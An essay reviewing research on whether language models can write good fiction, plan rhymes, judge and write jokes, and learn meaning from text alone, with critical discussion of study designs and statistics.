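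Readers still find generated poetry hard to identify. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people who knew English poetry and AI writing made 320 judgements and got 143 right, or 44.69 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets, because people can fail to tell two sets of poems apart even if the sets differ in ways that matter, as Davis's rule shows.

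### Trained writers against models

A better test would use good contemporary writers and expert judges. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They were given the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

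Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on a narrow collection of text. They made a separate version for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works except the passages the writers had to imitate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, readers also saw the original author's passage. The table shows how often they chose the model's version.

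| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written? | 57% | 70% |

The paper's main results are odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than percentages do. Trained writers chose the fine-tuned model's style 74 percent of the time, so the odds in its favour were 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and the odds in favour of the human passage were 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. Dividing 2.85 by 0.35 gives about 8.1, which matches the reported 8.16 apart from rounding. The table's percentages for prompted models were calculated from their odds ratios by reversing these steps.

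The AI passages lost clearly among the experts before fine-tuning but won afterwards, though only narrowly on quality. Fine-tuning also removed many of the habits that make AI prose recognisable. A detection program flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages as AI writing but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explained part of the experts' dislike of detectable prose before fine-tuning, but had no clear effect afterwards.

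General readers liked the models' prose even when the models had not been fine-tuned, but they agreed with each other very little. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54 percent preferred the AI versions.

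This is strong evidence that a model can write a page of literary prose that experts admire. It doesn't address Elkins's argument, because the instructions already specified what happened in each passage. Nobody had to invent a plot, plant a clue or prepare a change of feeling a hundred pages ahead. The human writers were also imitating another author's voice from 20 samples, whereas the fine-tuned model had trained on everything that author had published. The human writers might have done better in their own voices.

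The result would probably not surprise Elkins. In earlier work, she and Jon Chun fine-tuned GPT-2 and GPT-3 on individual authors and found even distinctive voices, such as William Faulkner's, fairly easy to reproduce, but the models could not keep a long story coherent.

### Choosing the rhyme before the line

Lady Catherine's visit works because Austen prepared for it. Some people argue that a language model can't prepare for anything, since it produces one word at a time. Rhyming poetry is a good test of this claim, because a poet who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word makes sense there.

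Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" in its activations at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern there, the model often wrote a different line, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a pattern for "green", the model could end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme. The same intervention at other words had no effect.

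So the model had chosen a likely ending and then written towards it. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ability in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They distinguished forward planning, in which a model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which that representation affects the words before the later one. To change a model's plan, they steered it at the end of the first line, using the difference between its average activations for two rhymes.

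Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The steering changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All of them chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have contained hints of the rhyme.

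*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports weaker results for backward planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Steering changed both the rhyme and the words before it. But when the researchers kept the altered words and stopped steering, the largest models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. The two findings are compatible because the models in this test could still use the first line, which Maar and colleagues had removed in theirs. The middle of a line may hint at a rhyme, but not strongly enough to override the line before it.

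These experiments refute the claim that predicting one word at a time rules out planning. But the planning in them spans only a line of verse, so they don't show that a model can plan a novel. Elkins accepts the finding with the same reservation. A model doesn't need to hold a long plan in its activations, though, because it can write an outline and consult it, as many novelists do.

### Ability, training or instructions?

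A dull story may result from the model's limited ability, its post-training, its prompt or the way it drafts. Tian and colleagues showed that the prompt matters. However, Elkins cites a 2025 student study in which expert prompting changed which conventions appeared in a model's stories but didn't reliably make the plots seem more diverse.

Post-training is a plausible cause of blandness because a good assistant and a good novelist need different habits. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Wickham has to lie convincingly, and Austen has to mislead her readers about him. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, argue that developers train assistants to avoid deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narration, all of which fiction often requires. They summarised human-written books at several levels of detail, then trained a model to expand a short prompt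 into increasingly detailed plans and finally into the original text. In May 2026 they reported that the model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on an evaluation of writing quality.

This shows that general assistants are not the best that current methods can produce. But the new model differed from them in several ways, since it had learned both to plan and to imitate human prose. To measure the effect of post-training alone, researchers would need to compare a base model with the assistant made from it, using the same outlines. Tian and colleagues also suspected that post-training made GPT-4's plots too positive, but they did not test a base model.

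Drafting in one pass also limits models. Once Austen knew how Wickham's story would end, she could go back and add a clue. A model that writes a novel straight through can't do that unless somebody sets up a process for revision. Elkins says the most successful approach she has found is to have a person help the model plan, evaluate and revise. In preliminary results from her group's study of complete AI-generated novels, the same model wrote markedly different fiction depending on the prompting, the workflow and how the researchers accessed it.

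*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) tests another change to the process, called NarraWorld, in which the model keeps structured notes about a story's world and characters. Readers scored 15 long stories, five for each of three methods. NarraWorld averaged 84.5 out of 100 overall, compared with 80.1 when the model simply had the full text so far. Its biggest advantage was in style and creativity, at 82 against 72, but it scored slightly lower on the coherence of the story's world, at 86 against 88. With five stories per method, these differences are only suggestive, and readers had no human stories for comparison.

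The abilities that Elkins describes are hardest to test, because somebody has to read whole books. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated AI-written books above 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency, but they judged each book from five passages. They couldn't tell from those whether a remark in chapter 2 takes on a new meaning in chapter 30. They also rated how engaging the books were, but the paper doesn't list engagement among the qualities that scored above 4. Agreement between raters was low, at 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

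Model judges would be faster, but they aren't reliable enough at judging single stories. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that they are good at ranking story-writing systems against each other but much less good at scoring individual stories. In a 2024 test, ratings by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had almost no correlation with experts' ratings. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, so even a good judge could not have matched them all. Newer judges may do better, but in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* the automatic scores for style and creativity had a correlation of only 0.38 with readers' scores.

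A more direct test would give readers complete novels by people and by a current model. The model would write some of its novels in a single draft, some from an outline and some with several rounds of revision. Readers could stop whenever they lost interest. Those who finished would say which events surprised them, whether those events made sense in retrospect, and which earlier scenes they now understood differently. If the revised novels did much better than the single drafts, the main problem would be the way models usually write. If readers abandoned all the model's novels at about the same point, the problem would more likely be a limit on the model's ability.

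## Can models judge jokes and make people laugh?

Researchers can test models far more easily on jokes than on novels, because most people can judge a joke in a few seconds but take days to read a novel.

Being good with jokes can mean explaining them, predicting which ones a crowd will like, or having a taste of one's own. These abilities don't always go together. A television producer may know what an audience will laugh at without finding it funny, and a scholar may explain a joke well without knowing whether anyone will laugh. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* that progress in labelling jokes doesn't necessarily lead to progress in explaining or writing them.

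### One joke, three theories

Humour researchers often discuss a joke that the linguist Victor Raskin analysed. A man with bronchitis goes to his doctor's house and whispers, "Is the doctor at home?" "No," the doctor's young wife whispers back. "Come right in."

According to incongruity-resolution theory, a joke breaks an expectation and then lets the listener find a reading that makes sense of the surprise. A patient who hears that the doctor is out should go home, so the wife's invitation is odd until the listener realises that she is treating the whispering man as a lover. The resolution matters as much as the surprise. "Come right in" has high surprisal after "No". "Buy some turnips" would have even higher surprisal, but it isn't much of a joke because nothing explains it.

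Raskin's script theory describes the two readings more exactly. A script is what people know about a familiar kind of event. Nearly every word of the joke fits two scripts, visiting a doctor and having an affair, which conflict over whether the doctor ought to be at home. The last line switches the listener from the first to the second. Raskin and Salvatore Attardo later expanded this into the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which describes a joke in six parts. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) bases its system for judging jokes on this theory.

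| Part | In the doctor joke |
|---|---|
| Script opposition | Visiting a doctor or having an affair |
| Logical mechanism | A whisper suits both |
| Situation | The doorstep of a doctor's house |
| Target | The absent husband |
| Narrative strategy | A question and an answer |
| Language | The exact words, with "Come right in" at the end |

Benign violation theory, which the psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed in 2010, focuses more on the listener. It holds that people laugh when something seems wrong and harmless at the same time. The wife is ready to betray her husband, which is wrong, but the characters are invented and nobody gets hurt. A listener who has just discovered his wife's affair may not find the joke harmless. BVAHAHA, a 2026 joke generator that Nebi Soyal worked on, follows this theory. It writes jokes that break a norm, and a separate check sends them back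 for revision if they contain hate speech or are too emotionally intense.

### What the theories leave out

All three theories also fit things that aren't funny. The bell-rope in "The Speckled Band" turns out to be a path for a snake. That resolves an incongruity and switches between scripts, but readers shudder rather than laugh. A car parked slightly over a white line is wrong but harmless, and hardly anyone laughs at it.

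The theories barely cover timing. A teller who pauses in the wrong place, or adds that the wife was having an affair, ruins the doctor joke without changing its scripts. Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues studied delivery in 90 filmed stand-up shows (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor*, CHum 2026). Across 24 topics, audiences laughed more at the ones where comedians moved less (a correlation of −0.75). The researchers connect this with standing still before a punchline, but an average over a whole topic can't show how much a comedian moves just before one.

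Delivery also complicates comparisons between people and machines. For *Evaluating Humor Generation in an Improvisational Comedy Setting*, three comedians on Dutch television each performed their own improvised jokes and jokes by GPT-4, so that the same people delivered both.

Whether a joke is funny also depends on the audience. When Mr Bennet reads out the letter about Darcy, he and Elizabeth hear the same incongruity, but only he is amused. Benign violation theory can explain this, since the rumour is harmless to him and painful to her, but only to someone who already knows how she feels. A listener may also lack the knowledge a joke requires. In a small test described in Miller and colleagues' proceedings, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble with Arabic jokes that depend on dialect words or on a clash between formal and everyday speech.

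Shared history can make almost anything funny. Two friends who heard the doctor joke in a disastrous wedding speech may laugh years later when one whispers "Come right in." Those words contain no joke, so no analysis of the text could find one. Comedians rely on a shorter shared history when they adjust to how an audience has reacted so far. *Can AI read the room?* (Balkin and Walton, 2025) considers this skill in relation to machines.

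### Matching, ranking and explaining captions

Researchers often use *The New Yorker*'s caption contest to test whether models understand jokes. Each week the magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in more than 6,000 suggestions. Other readers rate these as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, which produces a ranking.

In 2023 Jack Hessel and colleagues turned the contest into three tests. In matching, a model picks the caption that belongs to a cartoon from five candidates. In ranking, it picks the funnier of two captions for the same cartoon. In explanation, it writes out why a caption is funny.

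*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of matching in which a giant amoeba sits next to an annoyed man on an aeroplane. The right caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." One of the wrong captions is about medical bills costing an arm and a leg. A model can choose correctly by connecting "single-celled" with the amoeba and "seats" with the aeroplane, so matching tests a model's ability to identify what a joke refers to more than its ability to tell a good joke from a bad one.

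Ranking jokes depends more on taste. *Anamnesis* (2026) includes two captions that both sound like an estate agent making light of some danger: "It comes with sub-par schools but a world-class trauma center" and "If we time it right, I can get you in this house today." The second won, but someone who understood both perfectly could easily have chosen the first.

### Training a model on the crowd's votes

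Models were initially poor at ranking captions. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that versions of GPT-4 had picked the more popular caption only about 67 percent of the time, when guessing would score 50 percent. They used 379 contests to investigate why. The easier test paired a caption from the crowd's top ten with one ranked 1,000th to 1,009th. The harder test paired a caption ranked in the thirties with one ranked 300th to 309th.

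The models worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, and errors in those descriptions caused part of their difficulty. GPT-4o had made mistakes in 89 of the 379 descriptions. In one, it mentioned three eagles on a tree but missed that two of them were gossiping about the third's hairstyle. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's score on the easier test from 70 to 73 percent.

When GPT-4o received explanations written by o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, its score rose only from 73 to 76 percent, so a lack of explanations was not the main problem. A humour expert judged that more than 85 percent of these explanations captured what was funny. GPT-4o's own explanations lowered its score to 71 percent.

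Zhou and colleagues also told models to imagine being a reader of the *New Yorker*. The most successful of the nine characters they tried, a white female lawyer in her fifties from New York, raised GPT-4o's score from 73.5 to 76.5 percent. With 200 test pairs, this difference could easily be chance. Telling GPT-4o to be Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor who created the contest, made no difference.

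Training on the votes worked much better. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests and tested it on the other 100. They also gave pairs from 50 of the test contests to five experts, including well-known cartoonists and editors.

| Judge | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with instructions only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
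| GPT-4o, fine-tuned and given explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average expert | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The score of 67.3 percent is well below the 76 percent that GPT-4o reached in the earlier trials with the same kind of help, so the gain from fine-tuning may be smaller than it appears in the table. Zhou and colleagues say at one point that their model beat the best expert, but on the easier pairs the model scored 82.4 percent and Mankoff scored 85.3, a gap small enough to be chance.

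The test counts the caption the crowd preferred as the right answer. The model was trained on thousands of the crowd's choices, while the experts picked the caption they found funnier. A cartoonist who prefers an original caption to a popular one loses a point without having misunderstood anything. The experts also disagreed with each other. Two chosen at random agreed on 77 percent of the easier pairs and 68 percent of the harder ones, compared with 50 percent by chance.

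A model could already explain most of the jokes, but that knowledge alone hardly helped GPT-4o predict the vote, because it also had to learn what these particular voters liked.

### Training a model to look for the incongruity

Vural and colleagues tried to teach models to reason about jokes in the way incongruity-resolution theory describes. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that can process images, in three stages. It first learned to predict the text of podcasts, commentaries and books about cartoon captions, mixed with ordinary text. It then trained on 5,163 worked examples that described a cartoon, found what was odd in it and explained how a caption made sense of the oddity. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers, and for reasoning that referred to the picture and followed a caption writer's advice on style.

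| | Matching | Ranking | Easier pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 21 graduate students | 53% | 66% | 55% | 52% |
| Expert caption writer | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 83% | 63% | 69% | 55% |
| Qwen 72B before training | 56% | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Qwen 72B after training | 69% | 76% | 63% | 51% |

The training raised Qwen's ranking score by 20 points, to well above o3's, but Qwen still did no better than guessing on the harder pairs. o3, which had no special training in captions, remained the best model at matching and at both kinds of pairs from the later test.

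It is difficult to say how much of the gain came from the theory. In experiments on a smaller version of Qwen, the worked examples alone raised the ranking score only from 55 to 57 percent, the rewards alone raised it to 59, and all three stages together raised it to 64. Leaving out only the worked examples lowered the score from 64 to 52, the largest drop from removing any one stage, so the examples seem to have helped mainly in combination with the other stages.

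The expert answered every matching and ranking question correctly, but often disagreed with the crowd about the other pairs. Vural and colleagues suggest that experts look for originality and craft, while a crowd prefers captions that many people can enjoy. That is plausible, but the expert belonged to the research team and answered only 15 questions per test. The expert agreed with the crowd on nine of 15 pairs, or 60 percent, and somebody tossing a coin would do at least that well about 30 percent of the time. The experts in Zhou and colleagues' study agreed with the crowd much more often on similar pairs, so this one person's answers are weak evidence of a general disagreement between experts and the public.

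### Ten cards and one player

Cards Against Humanity is a deliberately offensive party game, unlike the fairly polite cartoon captions in *The New Yorker*. Players fill the blank in a sentence with the funniest card they have. In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) used records from an online version in which a single player picks the funniest of ten possible answers to each sentence.

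They discarded rounds that took less than ten seconds or more than two minutes, then sampled 4,947 of the rest. Between January and March 2026 they gave these to Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. They told the models that it was only a game and that being politically incorrect was fine. Each model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. It played every round twice, with the ten cards in a different order each time. Gemini failed to choose a card in 280 cases, probably because of content filters, and the researchers left out rounds in which any model had failed.

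| | How often the choices matched |
|---|---|
| Random card and the player | 10% |
| A model and the player | 13% to 18% |
| The most popular card and the player | 19% |
| Two different models | 21% to 45% |
| The same model, cards reordered | 50% to 63% |

Claude came closest to the players. The "most popular card" rule picks the card that had won most often in other rounds, regardless of the sentence it completed. This simple rule beat all five models. A more complex program that also used the sentence did hardly any better than the rule, at just under 20 percent.

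Fettach and colleagues conclude that the models share a sense of humour that differs from people's. All the models except GPT picked cards about bodies and bodily functions 31 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for human players. All five picked fewer cards about politics or identities such as race and gender than the players did. The researchers suspect safety training causes this, but they did not test models without it.

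Card order also affected some models' choices. DeepSeek favoured whichever card was third in the list, and Grok favoured the last. These habits don't explain why models agreed with each other, because the researchers compared choices the models made with the cards in different orders. A shared preference for certain subjects could explain part of the agreement.

### Why human agreement matters

The biggest gap in the experiment is that only one person played each round, so nobody knows how often two people would have chosen the same card from the ten. A match rate of 18 percent could be poor or excellent, depending on how often two players would agree.

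| | Favourite's share | Two players agree | Best possible score for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players with varied tastes | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Players with similar tastes | 60% | 38% | 60% |

The rate at which two players agree is the sum of the squares of each card's share. For the varied players that is 0.2² + 9 × 0.089², or about 0.11. A model with perfect knowledge of their tastes would pick the favourite every time and still match a player in only 20 percent of rounds. A score of 18 percent would therefore be close to the best possible for these players, and higher than their rate of agreement with each other, but it would be very poor for players with similar tastes.

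The models agreed with each other more than with the players, but without knowing how often two players agree, we can't conclude that models agree with each other more than people do. If two players would agree 38 percent of the time, most pairs of models might agree less often than most pairs of people.

The popular-card rule gives a firmer result because it shows at least 19 percent was achievable. But the rule was based on 84,110 other rounds, whereas the models had no information about these players. The comparison shows that the models hadn't already learned the players' taste. They might have learned it from examples, as GPT-4o did with captions.

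Studies usually find that people disagree a lot about what is funny. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and all agreed on 31.7 percent of them. If each person had chosen at random, all three would have agreed on 25 percent. For the *HaHackathon* competition, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 people rate each of 10,000 short texts. The competing programs were good at recognising which texts were meant to be funny, but worse at predicting which ones would divide the raters.

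### Whose taste does a model learn?

If people disagree this much, a model that learns one group's taste may fail with another. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, tested this with three collections of jokes, one with votes from Reddit, one from paid raters, and one from visitors to Humor Arena, a website where people compare jokes by language models. For each collection, they trained a small program to predict which of two jokes won, using 17 features such as exaggeration, wordplay and dark humour. Random guessing would be right half the time.

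| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The program trained on Reddit votes did very well on Reddit jokes but was almost useless on the other collections. The one trained on paid raters' judgments did much better with the other groups, so some preferences seem to be widely shared. Tikhonov and Ivanov give the example of a clear punchline. However, the collections differ in their jokes as well as their voters, and Reddit votes partly reflect how many people happened to see a post. Differences in taste therefore don't fully explain the drop from 83 to 51 percent.

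These programs predict other people's preferences. To have a taste of its own, a model would at least have to prefer some jokes consistently, and because of the jokes themselves. The models that played Cards Against Humanity partly met this standard. They repeated their choices far more often than the 10 percent expected by chance, but GPT picked a different card in half the rounds when the cards' positions changed.

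Fettach and colleagues also built a simple formula that predicted each model's choice from the position and subject of the cards, without using the sentence they completed. It was right 36 percent of the time for Grok and 17 percent for GPT. A model that picks the card about bodily functions whatever sentence it completes has a kind of taste, but this doesn't show that anything amuses it. Amusement may depend on having a body or a social life.

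### From pun templates to 25 jokes

Early programs made puns by following fixed rules. Such a program might start with the phrase "serial killer", replace "serial" with "cereal" because the two words sound the same, and use a template to produce "What do you call a murderer made of cornflakes? A cereal killer." The rules guarantee that the result has the form of a pun, but people still have to decide whether it's worth telling.

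ChatGPT had no such templates, but its jokes were hardly more varied. According to Tikhonov and Ivanov, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting found in 2023 that more than 90 percent of the 1,008 jokes they got from ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes. This finding doesn't measure how funny the jokes were. A decades-old joke may well be funny the first time someone hears it, and a person who asks for only one won't notice the repetition. Like the stories and morals that models write by default, the jokes showed what a model does without further guidance, not necessarily the best it can do.

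Zhou and colleagues describe a related complaint from a 2024 study by Piotr Mirowski and others, in which working stand-up comedians tried out language models. The comedians often found the material fluent but generic or bland. This is a demanding test, because a comedian needs material that no one else in the show could have written.

### Generated jokes against human ones

People without a professional interest in comedy have judged generated jokes more favourably. Tikhonov and Ivanov describe an earlier study by Tikhonov and Shtykovskiy in which people who didn't know who had written the jokes found generated ones about as good as human ones. The model listed associations with a subject, developed them and then combined them into jokes.

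In a study from Miller and colleagues' proceedings, Lemmens, Genette and colleagues collected insults from Comedy Central's celebrity roasts and had GPT-4o write others. People rated both kinds without knowing which was which, and the ratings for the two did not differ significantly. They were also poor at guessing which insults GPT-4o had written, even though it kept reusing certain phrases. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds were equally funny. The comedians' insults were also snippets of live performances, and they may be much funnier when delivered in front of their targets.

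Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that human jokes usually have an advantage in these comparisons. Comedians drop jokes that fail, and the public passes on only the ones it likes, but researchers often compare the surviving jokes with a model's unfiltered output. A fairer test would first filter the model's jokes in a similar way.

Tikhonov and Ivanov built this kind of selection into their system. For each task, it generated 50 jokes using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, then used the program trained on Humor Arena votes to choose one. They entered it in MWAHAHA, a 2026 competition in which systems had to write jokes that included an unlikely pair of words or responded to a recent headline. The organisers set these restrictions to encourage new jokes, according to SemEval's *MWAHAHA* page. People then chose the joke they preferred from each pair they were shown.

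The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), who ran the competition, also entered Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple instructions as a baseline, and it tied for first place in every category. Among the 37 teams, those that scored higher than the baseline did so by margins small enough to be chance. Using an audience's learned taste to select from 50 jokes may help, but the competition doesn't show that it helps much.

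A larger model may not be funnier either, at least to people. In another paper from Miller and colleagues' proceedings, Agrawal and Mamidi compared jokes that five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 wrote on 50 themes. The versions ranged from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters. A language model that judged the jokes ranked the five in order of size. People showed no significant preference overall, though they did prefer the largest version on the themes where they agreed with each other. A joke's length and which joke came first also influenced the model judge much more than they influenced people.

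The newest model in any of these studies is GPT-5.4. Amir, Ngo and colleagues had three professional comedians rate 200 of its jokes, 200 by GPT-4o and 80 from another system. They wanted to test whether a program could measure originality, not which model was funniest. The best measure combined several signs that a joke was unusual, such as how little it resembled a million jokes from Reddit. Its correlation with the comedians' ratings of originality was 0.40, which is 82 percent of the most any measure could have achieved, given how much the comedians disagreed.

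### A league table without an audience

Ajayi and Mitra's *HumorRank* replaces human voters almost entirely. Nine models each wrote a joke for each of 700 prompts. Pairing every joke with every other joke for the same prompt gave 36 contests per prompt, or 25,200 in total. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B judged all of them, and Qwen 2.5 72B judged them again. The judges had to name the funnier joke and identify features based on the General Theory of Verbal Humor, such as incongruity and wordplay.

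The results become ratings on the Elo scale, in which the gap between two ratings gives the probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

These are the top five models on the larger set of prompts.

| Model | Rating | Contests won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,315 | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,242 | 77% |
| HumorGen-7B | 1,098 | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,054 | 55% |
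| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,024 | 51% |

GPT-5 is 73 points ahead of Kimi K2, so its jokes should win about 60 percent of their contests. They should win about 82 percent of contests against Claude 3.5 Haiku's jokes.

HumorGen-7B is much smaller than the models ranked near it, and Ajayi and Mitra take its high position as evidence that specialised training can make up for small size. They created both HumorGen-7B and the 400 prompts on which it came third. It came fourth on the other 300, which were the headlines from MWAHAHA, so the result doesn't depend entirely on their own prompts.

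The two judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order, so the ranking is stable. It could still be wrong, because models can share preferences that people lack. Ajayi and Mitra therefore had three people judge 90 difficult pairs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 out of 1, and 0.43 when Llama was added as a fourth judge. By this measure, Llama was about as good a judge as one more person.

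A single judge can't stand in for an audience, though. If Llama favours long jokes, that bias will affect all 25,200 contests in the same direction, whereas in a vote by a thousand people, individual preferences like this would largely cancel out. Ajayi and Mitra swapped the order of the jokes to deal with one such bias, but only a large human vote on the same jokes could show how many others remain. The tournament included no jokes written by people, so GPT-5's first place shows only that it beat eight other models.

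## Can text alone teach what a feeling, a value or a joke is?

A model may predict which joke will win a vote without understanding the joke as the audience does. Some linguists think a model trained only on text must lack this understanding, because it has never come into contact with anything that words refer to. Their argument applies to every word, including words for objects, such as "coconut", and words for feelings, such as "grief".

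### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at finding patterns taps the cable, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and starts replying to A in B's place.

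The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A is satisfied because she assumes that somebody meant it. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, which are all she has. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have nothing useful to send.

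They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a person can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. When Elizabeth Bennet tells her father how amused she is, the conventional meaning of her words is that she finds the letter funny, but her intent is to stop him noticing that she is hurt. The argument has three premises:

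- **Definition:** meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
- **Training:** a language model learns only from expressions.
- **Missing information:** expressions alone don't contain enough information to recover the connection.

If all three are true, no amount of text can teach a model meaning.

Bender and Koller apply the training premise only to systems that learn purely by predicting text. They accept that photographs, labelled examples or records of real interactions could teach a system some meaning, so their argument only partly applies to an assistant that has also learned from images or people's ratings. Their definition of meaning is broad, since an intent can concern a bank account or an imaginary world. The argument therefore depends mostly on the missing-information premise. Someone can agree that meaning lies outside the text and still think that it can be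 inferred from the text.

Bender and Koller support this premise with two more examples. In the first, a model trained on a huge amount of Java code, but never shown a program running, has to say what a program outputs. In the second, a model trained on English text and, separately, on photographs without captions has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Both tests seem unfair, which Bender and Koller say is their point.

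The examples are convincing for physical things such as dogs and coconuts, but less so for states of mind, because people write about those all the time. Bender and Koller concede that Java code on the web includes tests that state the right output for a given input, though they think a developer would have to equip the model to recognise them. Novels similarly pair what characters say with what they feel. Austen gives Mr Bennet's joke, Elizabeth's reply and then what Elizabeth really felt. This is still only text, but words describe a wish to hide one's hurt much better than the look of a coconut.

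The octopus's failure with the bear problem was also a prediction about language models, and it has held up poorly. Bender and Koller gave the problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" A current model would give sensible advice. They could answer that it does so without understanding. They similarly suggested that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages ever translated as well as other systems, accurate translation might not require understanding. That position is consistent, but if good performance can't count against the argument, poor performance can't support it, and the argument then depends entirely on how understanding is defined.

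### Meaning as a place among other meanings

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the emphasis on the objects words refer to. They note that nobody can point to the thing that "justice" or "wit" stands for. Even a postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or, among intelligent ants, consist of a scent. Something is a stamp because of its relation to payment, letters and delivery. Philosophers call such relations a word's conceptual role. Piantadosi and Hill still count reference as part of that role for some words, but not all.

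They think text can reveal these relations because people's concepts produced it, just as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the movements it produces in the moon. They also cite a 1980 physics result showing that a record of one dimension is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system with several. The result shows that a limited record can hold more information than one would expect, but it doesn't show that novels are such a record of grief.

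Knowing how words relate to one another can still leave open what each word refers to. Suppose a learner knows six colour names and which are neighbours on a colour wheel, but has never seen a colour. It can match the names to the six colours in 12 ways that keep all neighbours together, because the wheel can be turned to six positions and also flipped over. If someone shows it which colour is red, two ways remain, because the other names could run in either direction. If someone also shows it orange, only one remains. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that language models, too, need only a few examples to connect what they have learned from text to the things the words refer to.

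The relations between emotion words are less symmetrical than those between colour words. People run away from what terrifies them and towards what delights them, so text alone gives good clues about which emotion each word names. Giving a model examples of emotions is harder. An engineer can show it a frightened face or a record of somebody's pulse, but these are signs of fear, and an example of the feeling itself would have to occur in the model.

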